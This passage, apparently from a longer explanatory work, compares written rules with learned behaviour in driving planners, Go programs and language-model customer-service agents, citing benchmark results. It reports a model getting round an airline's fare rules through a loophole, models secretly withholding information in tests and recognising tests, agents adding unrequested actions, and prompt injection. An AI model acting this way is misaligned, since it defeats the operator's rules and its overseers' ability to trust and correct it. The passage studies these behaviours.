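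Held-out recordings come from the same drivers on the same kinds of road, so a network can score well on them despite the mistake. A network can also learn misleading cues from other actors. If cars in the next lane usually stop for the same pedestrians, it can learn to stop when those cars do, and then fail to stop for a pedestrian when no other cars are around.

### What more data buys

Large driving datasets consist mostly of ordinary moments. Wang and colleagues estimate that a million samples from nuPlan, a widely used dataset, might include 350,000 in which the car is standing still and only one in which it changes lanes with another vehicle ahead. Failing to learn the lane change would barely lower a network's average training score.

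Engineers can train a planner on rare samples more often. Wang and colleagues first weighted the samples by scenario type, which lowered their planner's driving score from 81.9 to 80.1 out of 100. They then sorted the samples into 20 groups by the shape of the car's path and gave more weight to the rare shapes, which raised the score to 85.4. Weighting by scenario type had mostly added examples of already common paths, because a car can follow much the same path in different types of scenario.

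Weighting by path can miss rare encounters with unknown actors because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, their groups ignore what the other road users are doing. If a driver once passed a delivery robot by going straight on at normal speed, that sample is in one of the most common groups. Weighting also cannot add examples, so training can show the network the single lane change 100,000 times, but not a second lane change with a different gap.

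Collecting more data helps. In 2025, Waymo published a study of how driving models improve with scale, based on 500,000 hours of driving. The models' errors fell as a power law of the computing used for training, so each doubling of computing reduced them by roughly the same percentage. Their closed-loop results also improved. This progress is steady, but the computing it requires grows quickly. If every doubling cut errors by 10%, for instance, halving them would take almost 100 times as much computing.

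An average over 500,000 hours also mainly reflects common situations. Suppose that each of three features, such as a delivery robot, a missing manhole cover and a marching band, appears independently in one minute out of every thousand. In 500,000 hours, or 30 million minutes, each feature appears about 30,000 times and each pair appears together about 30 times. The chance that all three appear together even once is about 3%. Features of real streets aren't independent, so some combinations are more common than this and others are rarer, but there are far more combinations than any fleet can record.

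A network doesn't necessarily need to train on every combination of scene and action. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues trained driving models on about 4 million recorded demonstrations and reported that, with enough data, the models could handle some combinations missing from the training data. They also found that a few extra examples of a rare scenario considerably improved driving in that scenario. This suggests that engineers should deliberately search for rare events instead of just recording more traffic.

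Combining familiar parts works less well when one part changes the meaning of another. A network that has learned to stop at red lights and to avoid people in the road will probably stop at a red light with a person standing under it. If the person is a police officer waving traffic through, stopping is wrong, and the network needs examples of officers waving traffic through red lights.

### Learning from copies of itself

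Engineers can simulate dangerous situations as often as they want and use reinforcement learning to train a policy on them. In the driver that Lim and colleagues built, the policy earns up to 1 point per step for matching a desired speed. It loses half a point for each metre it is from the centre of its route, and smaller amounts for jerky steering and for pointing in the wrong direction. The penalty for a collision is 1 point plus the car's speed in metres per second, or 6 points for a crash at 5 m/s.

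A crash also ends the run, which is a bigger loss. In training, each step counts for 1% less than the one before, so an endless perfect drive would be worth about 100 points. The desired speed comes from a written calculation that accounts for nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs.

Engineers also have to choose how to control the simulated traffic. Recorded vehicles don't react to the learner, and vehicles that follow simple rules react in only a few ways. In self-play, copies of the same policy drive all the other cars, so engineers don't need recordings of people or a model of how people drive. The traffic is erratic at first because every copy drives badly, and it becomes more skilful as the policy improves.

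But all these drivers follow the same policy. Suppose two copies meet at the narrow gap beside the van and happen to learn that whichever edges to the right goes first. This works between copies, but a human driver who edges to the right may be pulling over to let the other car through, and then both will wait. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents BehaviorBench, a test suite that measures this kind of overfitting to training opponents, and reports it in policies trained by ordinary self-play.

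GigaFlow, a simulator and training method that researchers at Apple published in 2025, is meant to avoid the problem by giving each copy of the driver its own reward weights. These weights determine how much factors such as comfort or keeping to the middle of the lane count toward its reward. The network receives the weights as an input, so a single network can drive in many styles, and it has to drive among neighbours whose styles differ from its own.

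Distelzweig and colleagues report that GigaFlow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, more than 2,000 times as far as someone would drive in 50 years at 15,000 km a year. They consider the approach highly effective. GigaFlow's developers reported that the policy drove well in scenes taken from real recordings, although it had never trained on human driving.

Engineers still have to choose which weights to include, and the results can be unexpected. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy in a similar way with ten weights and selected an aggressive, a normal and a cautious style. The aggressive style had the most collisions, but the cautious one had slightly more than the normal one. They think the cautious style's hesitation in dense traffic provoked dangerous situations. The simulated drivers can also behave only in ways that some setting of the weights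 can produce. If every setting penalises collisions, for example, none of the drivers will try to cause one.

### Weak players who beat strong ones

The most famous success of self-play is in the board game Go, where programs trained this way play far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested whether such programs can handle any opponent by training another program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won nearly all its games against KataGo, even though it was a weak player in general and amateurs easily beat an early version of it.

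Their most effective attack lured KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones with a large ring of its own. The attacker then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it, and KataGo didn't react until it was too late. Strong players presumably seldom create such positions against each other, so few would have come up in KataGo's self-play. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the attack and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other Go programs.

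Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defences against the attack in 2024. The first trained the program on positions constructed to resemble the attack. The second alternated between training new attackers and retraining the program against them. The third replaced the usual type of network with a different one. Some of these defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. An expert who adds an exception to a rule base faces a similar problem, but can read what the exception covers.

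Go favours the defenders in some ways, because the rules never change, the whole board is visible, and training games are easy to generate. But the attackers could play a huge number of games against a fixed copy of their target, which ordinary road users have neither the opportunity nor a reason to do. The finding matters most where somebody gains from making a system fail, as an intruder in a computer network does. The finding also applies to driving, because people can share a trick that stops a car.

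### Working with strangers

Most strangers on a road would rather cooperate than compete. In 2010, Peter Stone, Gal Kaminka, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein named the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners "ad hoc teamwork". They asked for an agent that can join teammates its designer doesn't control, whom it has never met, and help them without agreeing on a plan first, as people do in a casual football game.

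In one approach, the agent keeps a library of earlier teammates, with a learned policy for working with each type. When it meets someone new, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate which type the newcomer resembles. The car made the same calculation about the driver at the gap, but here the types and likelihoods come from data. The approach has the same weakness when the newcomer's type is missing from the library.

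Researchers have tested other approaches in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained alongside a model fitted to recordings of human players did better with people. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues used no human recordings and instead trained an agent with many different self-play partners, including copies saved early in training that still played badly. This agent worked better with people than agents from ordinary self-play, probably because it had learned to cope with slow or confused partners.

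Training with varied partners can teach a policy to wait and to watch what the other person does, but not what a signal means in a particular place. Flashing headlights at a narrow gap may mean "I'll wait" in one country and "I'm coming through" in another. Self-play cannot discover which meaning is used locally, however long it runs, because either would work if everyone used it. The policy has to learn the local meaning from recordings of people driving there, or someone has to specify it by hand.

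## Pretrained models that read rules as text

A system can't learn from self-play what flashing headlights mean in a particular country, but drivers there have explained it in writing many times. A large language model is a neural network that learns from such writing. Developers first train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model much of the common knowledge that Cyc's staff wrote down by hand, along with many exceptions that no engineer would think to list. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, so a company can state a rule in ordinary language instead of programming it.

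### From text to action

A language model becomes an agent when other software carries out part of its output. For example, an airline's agent might write the command "cancel_reservation" and a booking number. A program then runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A vision-language-action model controls a moving machine in the same way, but it takes in camera images as well as text, and part of its output encodes a movement.

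Google DeepMind's 2023 model RT-2 showed why roboticists wanted pretraining. Its developers took a model pretrained on images and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of a robot arm. When someone asked for the extinct animal among some toys, the arm picked up the dinosaur, although nobody had demonstrated that task.

This knowledge would also help with the ambulance that the car's four rules failed to handle. An engineer could replace the rules with one sentence: "Pass a parked vehicle slowly, unless people beside it need the road." The engineer doesn't have to define "need" or list stretchers, because the model was trained on many descriptions of people unloading things. The sentence also covers an owner chasing a delivery robot down the ramp. Ginsberg and Smith had no solution for conditions that a program's vocabulary cannot express, and ordinary language makes that problem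 much smaller.

But a model may not act on what its training text contains. AutoVLA, which Luo and colleagues retrained to brake for pedestrians, is a vision-language-action model built on a pretrained model. Many web pages warn drivers that children run out from behind parked vehicles. Yet before the retraining, AutoVLA did very badly at slowing down as it approached a parked vehicle, because its driving recordings lacked such scenes.

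### Told, trained or enforced

Suppose an airline doesn't want its AI agent to refund non-refundable tickets. It can put the rule in the prompt, the text the model receives before the conversation starts. It can train the model on examples until it refuses such refunds without being told to. Or it can program the refund system to reject the command.

A prompt or extra training only changes how likely the model is to write the command. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and software picks one, often partly at random. This calculation does not compare the finished command with the rule. Many current models write out reasoning first and may check the command against the rule there, but that check is also generated text and can be wrong.

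If customers ask for a forbidden refund 10,000 times a month and the model grants 1% of those requests, the airline pays 100 forbidden refunds a month. A check in the refund system would block all of them if the ticket type is recorded correctly. However, the check can only use conditions that someone has programmed. If the airline makes an exception for bereaved passengers, the software needs a field for bereavement, and someone has to decide what counts as proof.

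*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on some rules that software enforces and others that appear only in a written policy. For example, the shop's software returns an error if the agent tries to exchange an item from an order that hasn't arrived. The airline's baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership and cabin, but only the written policy contains that rule. The agent enters how many bags to charge for, and the software accepts the number.

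Rules in a prompt have a further weakness when the agent deals with strangers, because the customer's words go into the same stream of text as the rules. A customer could not change R1's rules by writing on an order form, but if a customer tells a language model that a manager has approved an exception, that sentence helps determine what the model writes next. Attackers can also put instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Developers train models to give such text less authority than the company's prompt, but this ranking is also learned and can fail.

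### Rules and judgement in the developers' documents

AI companies face the same choice when they decide how a model should behave in general. Anthropic's published answer is a long document describing the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. In *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Azar (2026) reports that the company released the document in January 2026 and uses it directly in training to produce examples and rank responses.

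Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that clear rules let people see in advance what the model should do and more easily tell when it has done something else. Rules also don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make the model harder to manipulate. But they "often fail to anticipate every situation", and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. This happened when R1 completed orders that the factory wanted left incomplete.

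Anthropic therefore generally prefers to cultivate judgement and to explain any rules it wants followed. It thinks rules make most sense when errors would do great harm, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would reward manipulation. The document contains a few hard constraints, including a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

Anthropic also argues, for learned systems only, that training on one narrow rule may change behaviour elsewhere. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person. A model trained on that rule might learn to put protecting itself above the person's needs, and do the same in other conversations. A written rule can also cause problems elsewhere, as the ambulance case showed, but engineers can trace them.

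OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised since. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* fairly calls it "more prescriptive", but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI reserves rules that nobody can override for the most serious cases and handles much of the rest with defaults that developers or users may change. It also tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as the wording. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the company that built the application, then the user's. In R1, the more specific rule took priority, whereas the Model Spec ranks instructions mainly by who gave them. This is useful with strangers, since a customer can easily write a very specific instruction.

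OpenAI trains its reasoning models on written policy with a method called deliberative alignment, which it described in December 2024. A model first receives requests with the relevant policy and writes out how the policy applies before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results. OpenAI then trains the model on the highest-graded examples with the policy removed from the request, so the model has to recall it. After that, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, again with a grader that has the policy.

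This training addresses one weakness of imitation learning. AutoVLA had to infer the braking rule from examples and missed half of it, whereas a model trained this way also learns the rule's wording. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether the method could stop models from secretly withholding or distorting information relevant to their tasks. In artificial situations designed to provoke this behaviour, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model did it fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also identified the situation as a test more often, which may explain part of the improvement.

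The hard constraints in both documents are hard only in that they take priority over the rest of the text. Unless separate software enforces them, compliance still depends on training. Both companies therefore need to measure how reliably their models follow written rules.

### A policy, a customer and a database

In τ-bench, the agent receives a company's written policy, a set of software tools and a customer to serve. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden description of who the customer is and what they want. For example, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The policy lets her do only one of these, and if she has to choose, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The original version has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

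Yao and colleagues designed each task so that only one final state of the company's database is correct. After the conversation, a program checks whether the agent has left the database in that state and given the customer any information the task requires. The agent can word its messages in any way.

They also tested whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Their measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at one task, its estimated pass^1 for that task is 75%. Its estimated pass^2 is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain no failure, and its estimated pass^4 is zero.

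The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of single attempts in the shop and 35% at the airline. In the shop, its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, that chance would have been only about 2%. The agent therefore succeeded reliably on some tasks and inconsistently or almost never on others, and a company might be able to identify in advance which requests to hand to a person.

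Yao and colleagues then removed the policy from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had mostly been relying on general knowledge of how shops work. At the airline, which had more unusual rules, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The policy changed what the agent did there, but the agent still failed two-thirds of the tasks even with the policy in its prompt.

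These failures do not measure how often an agent breaks a rule. In a sample of 36 failures in the shop, about a quarter came from wrong decisions, such as exchanging one item when the policy allowed only one exchange for all the items. More than half came from wrong details or information, such as choosing the wrong lamp. Some violations also don't count as failures. An agent that skips the customer confirmation required before a return can still leave the database correct and get full marks.

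Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers, vague descriptions and contradictions in the policy. Low scores on the original airline tasks are therefore partly due to faults in the test. The contradictions also show that rules written in ordinary language can still be inconsistent.

Scores on the corrected tasks are much higher. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent with 83.1% accuracy and a score of 0.77 out of 1 for consistency, meaning it reached the same outcome in repeated attempts. Another agent was 80.8% accurate but scored 0.65 for consistency, lower than the 0.69 of an agent that was 32.1% accurate. An agent can be consistent because it keeps making the same mistake, so a buyer needs both figures.

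### A way around the fare rules

In one airline task, the policy says that passengers with basic economy tickets can't change their flights. They can change cabin, however, and passengers in other cabins can change flights. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 found an exception that the policy's writers had missed, which was to upgrade a distressed customer's cabin and then change the flight.

The benchmark required a refusal, so it counted the model's solution as a failure. Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in its announcement, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). Anthropic's more detailed report on the model, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes the same behaviour as exploiting a loophole, apparently out of empathy for customers in difficulty.

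Both descriptions are reasonable. An airline might welcome a passenger who pays for a better cabin to get a flexible ticket. It would probably object if the agent then moved the passenger back to economy, since the original fare was cheap because it couldn't be changed. The policy didn't state the rule's purpose, so the model used its own judgement, which favoured the customer.

Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the wording was made more explicit and explained that the aim was to prevent every route to a change. This is an advantage over R1, whose maintainers would have had to write a rule for each route. But somebody first had to notice the loophole, just as somebody had to notice R1's mistakes. An airline could also close the loophole in software by recording that a ticket began as basic economy and refusing flight changes on it from then on.

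### Seven hundred documents

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), the customer can act too, for example by changing settings on a phone while the agent gives advice. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves. The test has since become easy for language models, with a top score of 99.1% on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*.

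*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) makes the policy much harder to find and apply. Its fictional bank has 698 documents about products, procedures and tools, and a typical task, of the 97 in total, requires information from about 19 of them. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best agent succeeded in 25.52% of single attempts, and no agent scored above 13.40% on pass^4.

Searching was only part of the problem, because the best score rose to just 39.69% when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many agents followed the order in which the customer asked. Each document was clear on its own, but the rules were difficult in combination, which also made R1 and XCON hard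 to maintain.

In another task, the customer claims that the bank has approved all of his disputes and asks for the money. The bank's system shows that a dispute is still under review, but many agents issued the credit anyway. Believing false claims like this caused only about 4% of failures. The share could be higher in a real bank, because people who learn that a false claim works will make it more often.

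Scores have risen quickly. *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on single attempts and 20.6% on pass^4. At those rates, an agent that has just completed a task has a 55% chance of completing it three more times in a row. Sierra also found that many models take the right actions and then add unrequested ones, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a replacement card. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* put Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Different testers gave the agents different search tools, so the increases are approximate.

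All these customers are language models following scripts, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they lack much of the variety of real people. The tasks are harder when the customers speak. In Sierra's *τ-voice*, which reuses the tasks from τ-bench, the best voice agent reached 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text. Voice agents had improved from 30% in eight months, so this gap may not last long.

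### A language model at the wheel

Driving decisions often can't take the few seconds that a customer can wait for an answer. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) built a driving planner from a small language model and compared it with a rule-based planner in closed-loop simulation.

The rule-based planner RAD improves on an earlier one, PDM-Closed. Both generate many possible paths, score each with a written formula for safety, progress and comfort, and follow the best. RAD can change lanes, which PDM-Closed can't, and it recomputes its routes at every step instead of keeping the ones computed at the start. It also relaxes some traffic rules when the road is blocked. RAD considers typical paths from recordings of human drivers too, but it still uses the written formula to choose.

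LAD is a language-model planner that receives a list of lanes and objects instead of camera images and chooses among typical human paths. It can produce a plan in 43 milliseconds, or in 102 milliseconds if it first writes up to ten tokens of text. Earlier language planners often took much longer.

Higher scores are better in all three tests:

| Planner | Val14, ordinary driving | Test14-Hard, difficult cases | InterPlan, added obstacles and traffic |
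|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.12 | 75.19 | 42 |
| RAD | 92.31 | 80.53 | 72 |
| LAD | 78.40 | 70.77 | 40 |

RAD won every test, with its largest lead on InterPlan, where unusual obstacles might have been expected to favour general knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard cases only required a planner that could change lanes. A hybrid that added LAD's path to the candidates scored by the written formula reached 74 on InterPlan. They see this as evidence that rules and language complement each other, but the hybrid beat RAD alone by only two points.

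The language itself contributed little to LAD's driving. When the researchers added LAD's components one at a time, the language model and its training on driving questions and descriptions raised the Test14-Hard score by less than two points, whereas adding stationary objects such as cones and barriers to the input had raised it by almost nine. When planning, LAD only filled in a fixed sentence with the type of situation and the manoeuvre, such as crossing an intersection and turning left, so its text could not explain why a police officer's signal overrides a red light.

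The comparison is weaker evidence about larger models that see the street through cameras. LAD's language model has only 0.6 billion parameters, and some of LAD's deficit came from the software that turned its paths into steering. Replacing that software added four points in ordinary driving. LAD also had no written traffic rules to obey, so the experiment tests whether language helps a car drive, but not whether a car will follow written instructions.

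### What an instruction can limit

Instructions do change behaviour. GPT-4o did three times as well on the airline tasks with the policy as without it, and a clearer sentence closed the loophole in the fare rules. A model that usually follows a page of instructions correctly can be useful to a company that would otherwise need hundreds of rules, especially if someone can reverse the model's mistakes.

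An instruction is much weaker as a limit on what a system can do. A limit matters most when someone is trying to get past it, and most of these tests use customers who aren't trying very hard. The tests are also too small to reveal rare failures reliably. If an agent broke an important rule once in every 1,000 conversations, running all 97 banking tasks four times would show no violation about two-thirds of the time. At 10,000 conversations a day, it would break the rule about ten times a day.

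According to the Anthropic report that thezvi quotes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a way around the fare rules without explicit instruction, and this behavior persisted across several versions of the model that the company tested.

Software outside the model can block a precisely defined action, such as a transfer above a certain amount, whatever the model writes. A bank can't do the same for "don't mislead the customer", because no program can list every misleading sentence. For rules like that, the bank has to rely on instructions, training and people who review the conversations.

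## Rule-based and learned systems on the same tests

The three tests on which the rule-based planner RAD beat the language-model planner LAD all build on nuPlan, a collection of 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities. nuPlan includes a simulator in which a planner takes over one of the recorded cars and drives it in closed loop. Developers of both rule-based and learned planners use it, so their results are directly comparable.

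The results also depend on how the simulator moves the other vehicles. In non-reactive mode they repeat their recorded movements, even if the planner's car is now in their way. In reactive mode they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for driving behind another vehicle:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*w*)⁴ − (*g*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *w* the driver's desired speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *g* the desired gap. Suppose *a* is 1 m/s², *w* is 15 m/s, and *g* is 1 metre plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s, *g* is 16 metres. With a gap of 20 metres the car accelerates at 0.16 m/s², and with a gap of 10 metres it brakes at about 1.8 m/s². IDM traffic is orderly and easy to predict because the formula has no term for a vehicle in the next lane or for what another driver may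 be about to do.

### How PDM-Closed drives

PDM-Closed is the rule-based planner against which developers usually compare new ones. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, it won the nuPlan challenge in 2023.

At each step, PDM-Closed assumes that every other actor will keep its present speed and direction for the next four seconds. It then generates 15 candidate paths along its own lane. In their study of forecasting, Distelzweig and colleagues list these as five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, each combined with three positions: the middle of the lane, 1 metre to the left and 1 metre to the right. The planner simulates each candidate, using the IDM formula to slow the car behind vehicles ahead, and scores it on progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. A candidate that causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to make progress scores zero. The car starts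 to follow the highest-scoring candidate, and the planner repeats the process.

PDM-Closed can get past a parked van that blocks only the edge of the lane by using a candidate 1 metre to the left. It can't change lanes, so if the van fills the lane, every candidate ends behind it and the car waits until the van moves. The planner also forecasts only the actors in its record. If the record contains nobody behind the van, slowing down only reduces progress, so nothing makes PDM-Closed pass at the 4 m/s that Luo and colleagues' rule requires.

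PDM-Closed scores its candidate plans using written rules for safety, progress and comfort that closely resemble nuPlan's own, so it can estimate in advance roughly how many points each plan would earn. Planners trained by imitation learn to copy human drivers instead, including habits such as speeding that lose points on nuPlan. The comparison therefore partly measures how closely each planner's objective matches the benchmark's.

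This doesn't explain all of PDM-Closed's success, however. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested planners built from standard textbook methods, with their own scoring instead of a copy of nuPlan's. The best scored 90.4 out of 100 on Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes, while PDM-Closed scored 92.1. Look had tuned the settings on 84 training scenes to raise the official score, so these planners were also optimized for the benchmark, though less directly.

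### Current planners and rare scenes

Wang and colleagues compiled scores for rule-based, learned and hybrid planners. These are for reactive traffic:

| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-Hard | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 82.4 | 69.2 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 85.4 | 73.1 | 37.0 |
| PLUTO | hybrid | 89.9 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
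| FlowDrive* | hybrid | 93.0 | 82.0 | 44.1 |

PDM-Closed beats both purely learned planners in every column. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, comes close on ordinary scenes, with 90.6 on Val14 in Look's comparison. FlowDrive*, the best hybrid, beats them all. It creates 30 candidates by shifting the learned planner's path sideways while the path is still being generated, then uses PDM-Closed's hand-written scoring rules to choose the best. The learned planner gives those rules better candidates to choose from than simple options such as staying in lane at 60% of the speed limit.

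Test14-Hard is biased against PDM-Closed, because its designers chose the scenes on which PDM-Closed did worst. Even so, the ranking depends on whether the traffic reacts. In the same scenes with non-reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scores only 65.1 and FlowDrive scores 77.9.

interPlan consists of 80 nuPlan scenes that its designers altered by hand to make them rarer and harder. In some a pedestrian suddenly steps out, and in others the car has to steer around parked vehicles. Most planners score below 45. PDM-Closed's failures are mostly failures to get anywhere: in Distelzweig and colleagues' run, it scored 91 out of 100 for avoiding collisions but only 45 for progress along the route.

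Those scores are better evidence about PDM-Closed than about written rules, since RAD scored 72 with rules that allow lane changes. Distelzweig and colleagues similarly added candidates for every lane along the route, and report that their planner beat earlier ones by a large margin. interPlan has only 80 scenes, each worth up to 1.25 points, so PLUTO's lead over PDM-Closed could come from just two of them.

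### More realistic traffic

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the IDM vehicles with learned ones. For each scene, the software uses distance, speed and heading to pick the vehicles most likely to interact with the planner's car. A network trained on traffic data controls those vehicles and updates them ten times a second. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

Rule-based IDM vehicles and learned vehicles behave differently at junctions. In one scene, an IDM vehicle followed the middle of its lane into the path of the planner's car, while the learned vehicle adjusted its turn to leave room. Elsewhere in the scene, the learned vehicle yielded where the IDM vehicle took the right of way.

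On Test14-Hard, the change put two learned planners ahead of PDM-Closed, which fell from 75.2 to 67.3. Diffusion Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7, and PlanTF rose from 60.3 to 73.4. On a random selection of scenes, PDM-Closed still led Diffusion Planner, but its lead shrank from 8.4 points (91.6 to 83.2) to 2.1 points (90.6 to 88.5).

Peng and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic had inflated the scores of rule-based planners. In one of the checks supporting this, they replayed the human driver's recorded path through Test14-Hard. The path scored only 68.8 in IDM traffic, lower than PDM-Closed, but 85.9 in learned traffic. A test that gives real human driving such a low score is probably unrealistic in some way.

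Their own test may have the opposite bias, though. The learned vehicles imitate recorded traffic and many others replay it, so if a planner does what the human driver did, the same gaps will open for it. This favours imitation even if another manoeuvre would have been equally safe. Learning from data also did not guarantee improvement, since RasterModel, an older learned planner, lost points in the new traffic.

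### Eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues published in May 2026, varies the traffic much more widely. It uses two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, one chosen at random and the other made up of the scenes that scored highest for how much interaction the human driver faced. They scored each scene by counting crossing paths, near-collisions, nearby vehicles, and braking or steering close to others, then halved the total if the driver could reach the goal without turning or changing lanes.

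A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach the goal. Otherwise its score depends on staying aligned with the lane (50%), staying near the middle (30%) and comfort (20%).

Eight kinds of traffic surround it. One follows IDM, one repeats the recordings without reacting, and one uses SMART, a network trained to imitate human traffic. Another consists of copies of a policy trained by self-play. The other four use a second self-play policy, trained with varying reward weights, in an aggressive, normal or cautious style or a mixture of all three.

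These are the scores on the interactive scenes for PDM-Closed, SMART, the first self-play policy, and a hybrid of that policy with PDM-Closed:

| Traffic | PDM-Closed | SMART | Self-play | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 24.0 | 27.7 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| Self-play copies | 29.1 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| SMART | 30.4 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 54.1 |
| Recorded, non-reactive | 20.6 | 37.7 | 38.8 | 41.7 |
| Aggressive | 34.0 | 34.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
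| Normal | 29.6 | 33.2 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Cautious | 16.5 | 21.5 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| Mixed styles | 24.6 | 29.5 | 51.5 | 56.7 |

On one set of scenes, the self-play policy beats PDM-Closed in all eight kinds of traffic. On the random scenes, PDM-Closed wins in all eight, for example by 63.7 to 58.8 with IDM traffic. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of scenes but not on which of the eight kinds of traffic is used.

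The reason is mostly that PDM-Closed usually fails to reach the goal. On interactive scenes with IDM traffic, it reached the goal 24.8% of the time, against 80.2% for the self-play policy. This is to be expected, because the selection favoured scenes that require a turn or a lane change, and PDM-Closed can't change lanes. Cautious traffic also worsened its results, since a planner that waits for other drivers may never start moving when they stop to give way.

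The self-play policy gets further but drives less smoothly and causes more collisions. In those same scenes, it was at fault for a collision in 4.0% of runs, compared with 1.7% for PDM-Closed. The benchmark gives a score of zero to both a car that waits safely until time runs out and one that crashes, though a passenger would strongly prefer the first. Someone choosing a planner for a real street could therefore reasonably pick the one with the lower score.

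### Skilled among its own kind

BehaviorBench also shows how much a self-play policy can depend on the copies of itself it trained with. The self-play policy caused collisions in 0.5% of the interactive scenes when surrounded by these copies. The rate was 4.0% with IDM traffic, 4.6% with SMART, 5.9% with cautious drivers and 21.2% with recorded traffic.

Recorded vehicles never give way, so a policy that has learned to expect cooperation will drive into gaps that don't open. The figure probably exaggerates the danger on real roads, where most drivers react. But PDM-Closed caused collisions in only 3.1% of the same scenes, so it was possible to avoid the recorded traffic. The 4.6% with SMART may be a better guide to ordinary traffic, because SMART scored highest for realism among the simulated drivers.

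More training did not solve the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the policy at several points during training, which lasted 100 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or more than 300 years of driving. Among copies of itself, the policy had a collision rate close to zero throughout. With IDM traffic, the rate stayed about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap. As with GigaFlow, the more promising remedy is to vary the other drivers during training.

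The hybrid uses PDM-Closed to drive if at least one of its 15 candidates scores above zero. Otherwise, it simulates the eight actions that the self-play policy ranks highest for one second each and picks the one with the highest written score. With IDM traffic, the hybrid caused collisions in 0.5% of the interactive scenes, fewer than either PDM-Closed or the self-play policy alone, and reached the goal in 66.7%.

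It was also the best planner in fifteen of the sixteen combinations of traffic and scenes, but with recorded traffic it still caused collisions in 14.6% of the interactive scenes. The learned policy takes over only when every written candidate has failed, so its wrong predictions about other drivers affect the hardest moments. The one-second check may not catch these errors, because it assumes everyone else will keep the same speed.

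The gain nearly disappeared on nuPlan. The hybrid scored 92.5 on Val14 and 43.2 on interPlan, against 92.1 and 41.7 for PDM-Closed. nuPlan's simulator was too slow to check eight actions at each step, so the hybrid used the policy's first choice there.

BehaviorBench leaves out much of what makes driving among strangers difficult. It has no traffic lights or stop signs, and pedestrians and cyclists only repeat their recorded movements. Planners also receive the positions of nearby road users directly, including those a real car could not see, such as someone behind a parked van.

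### Written planners with learned perception

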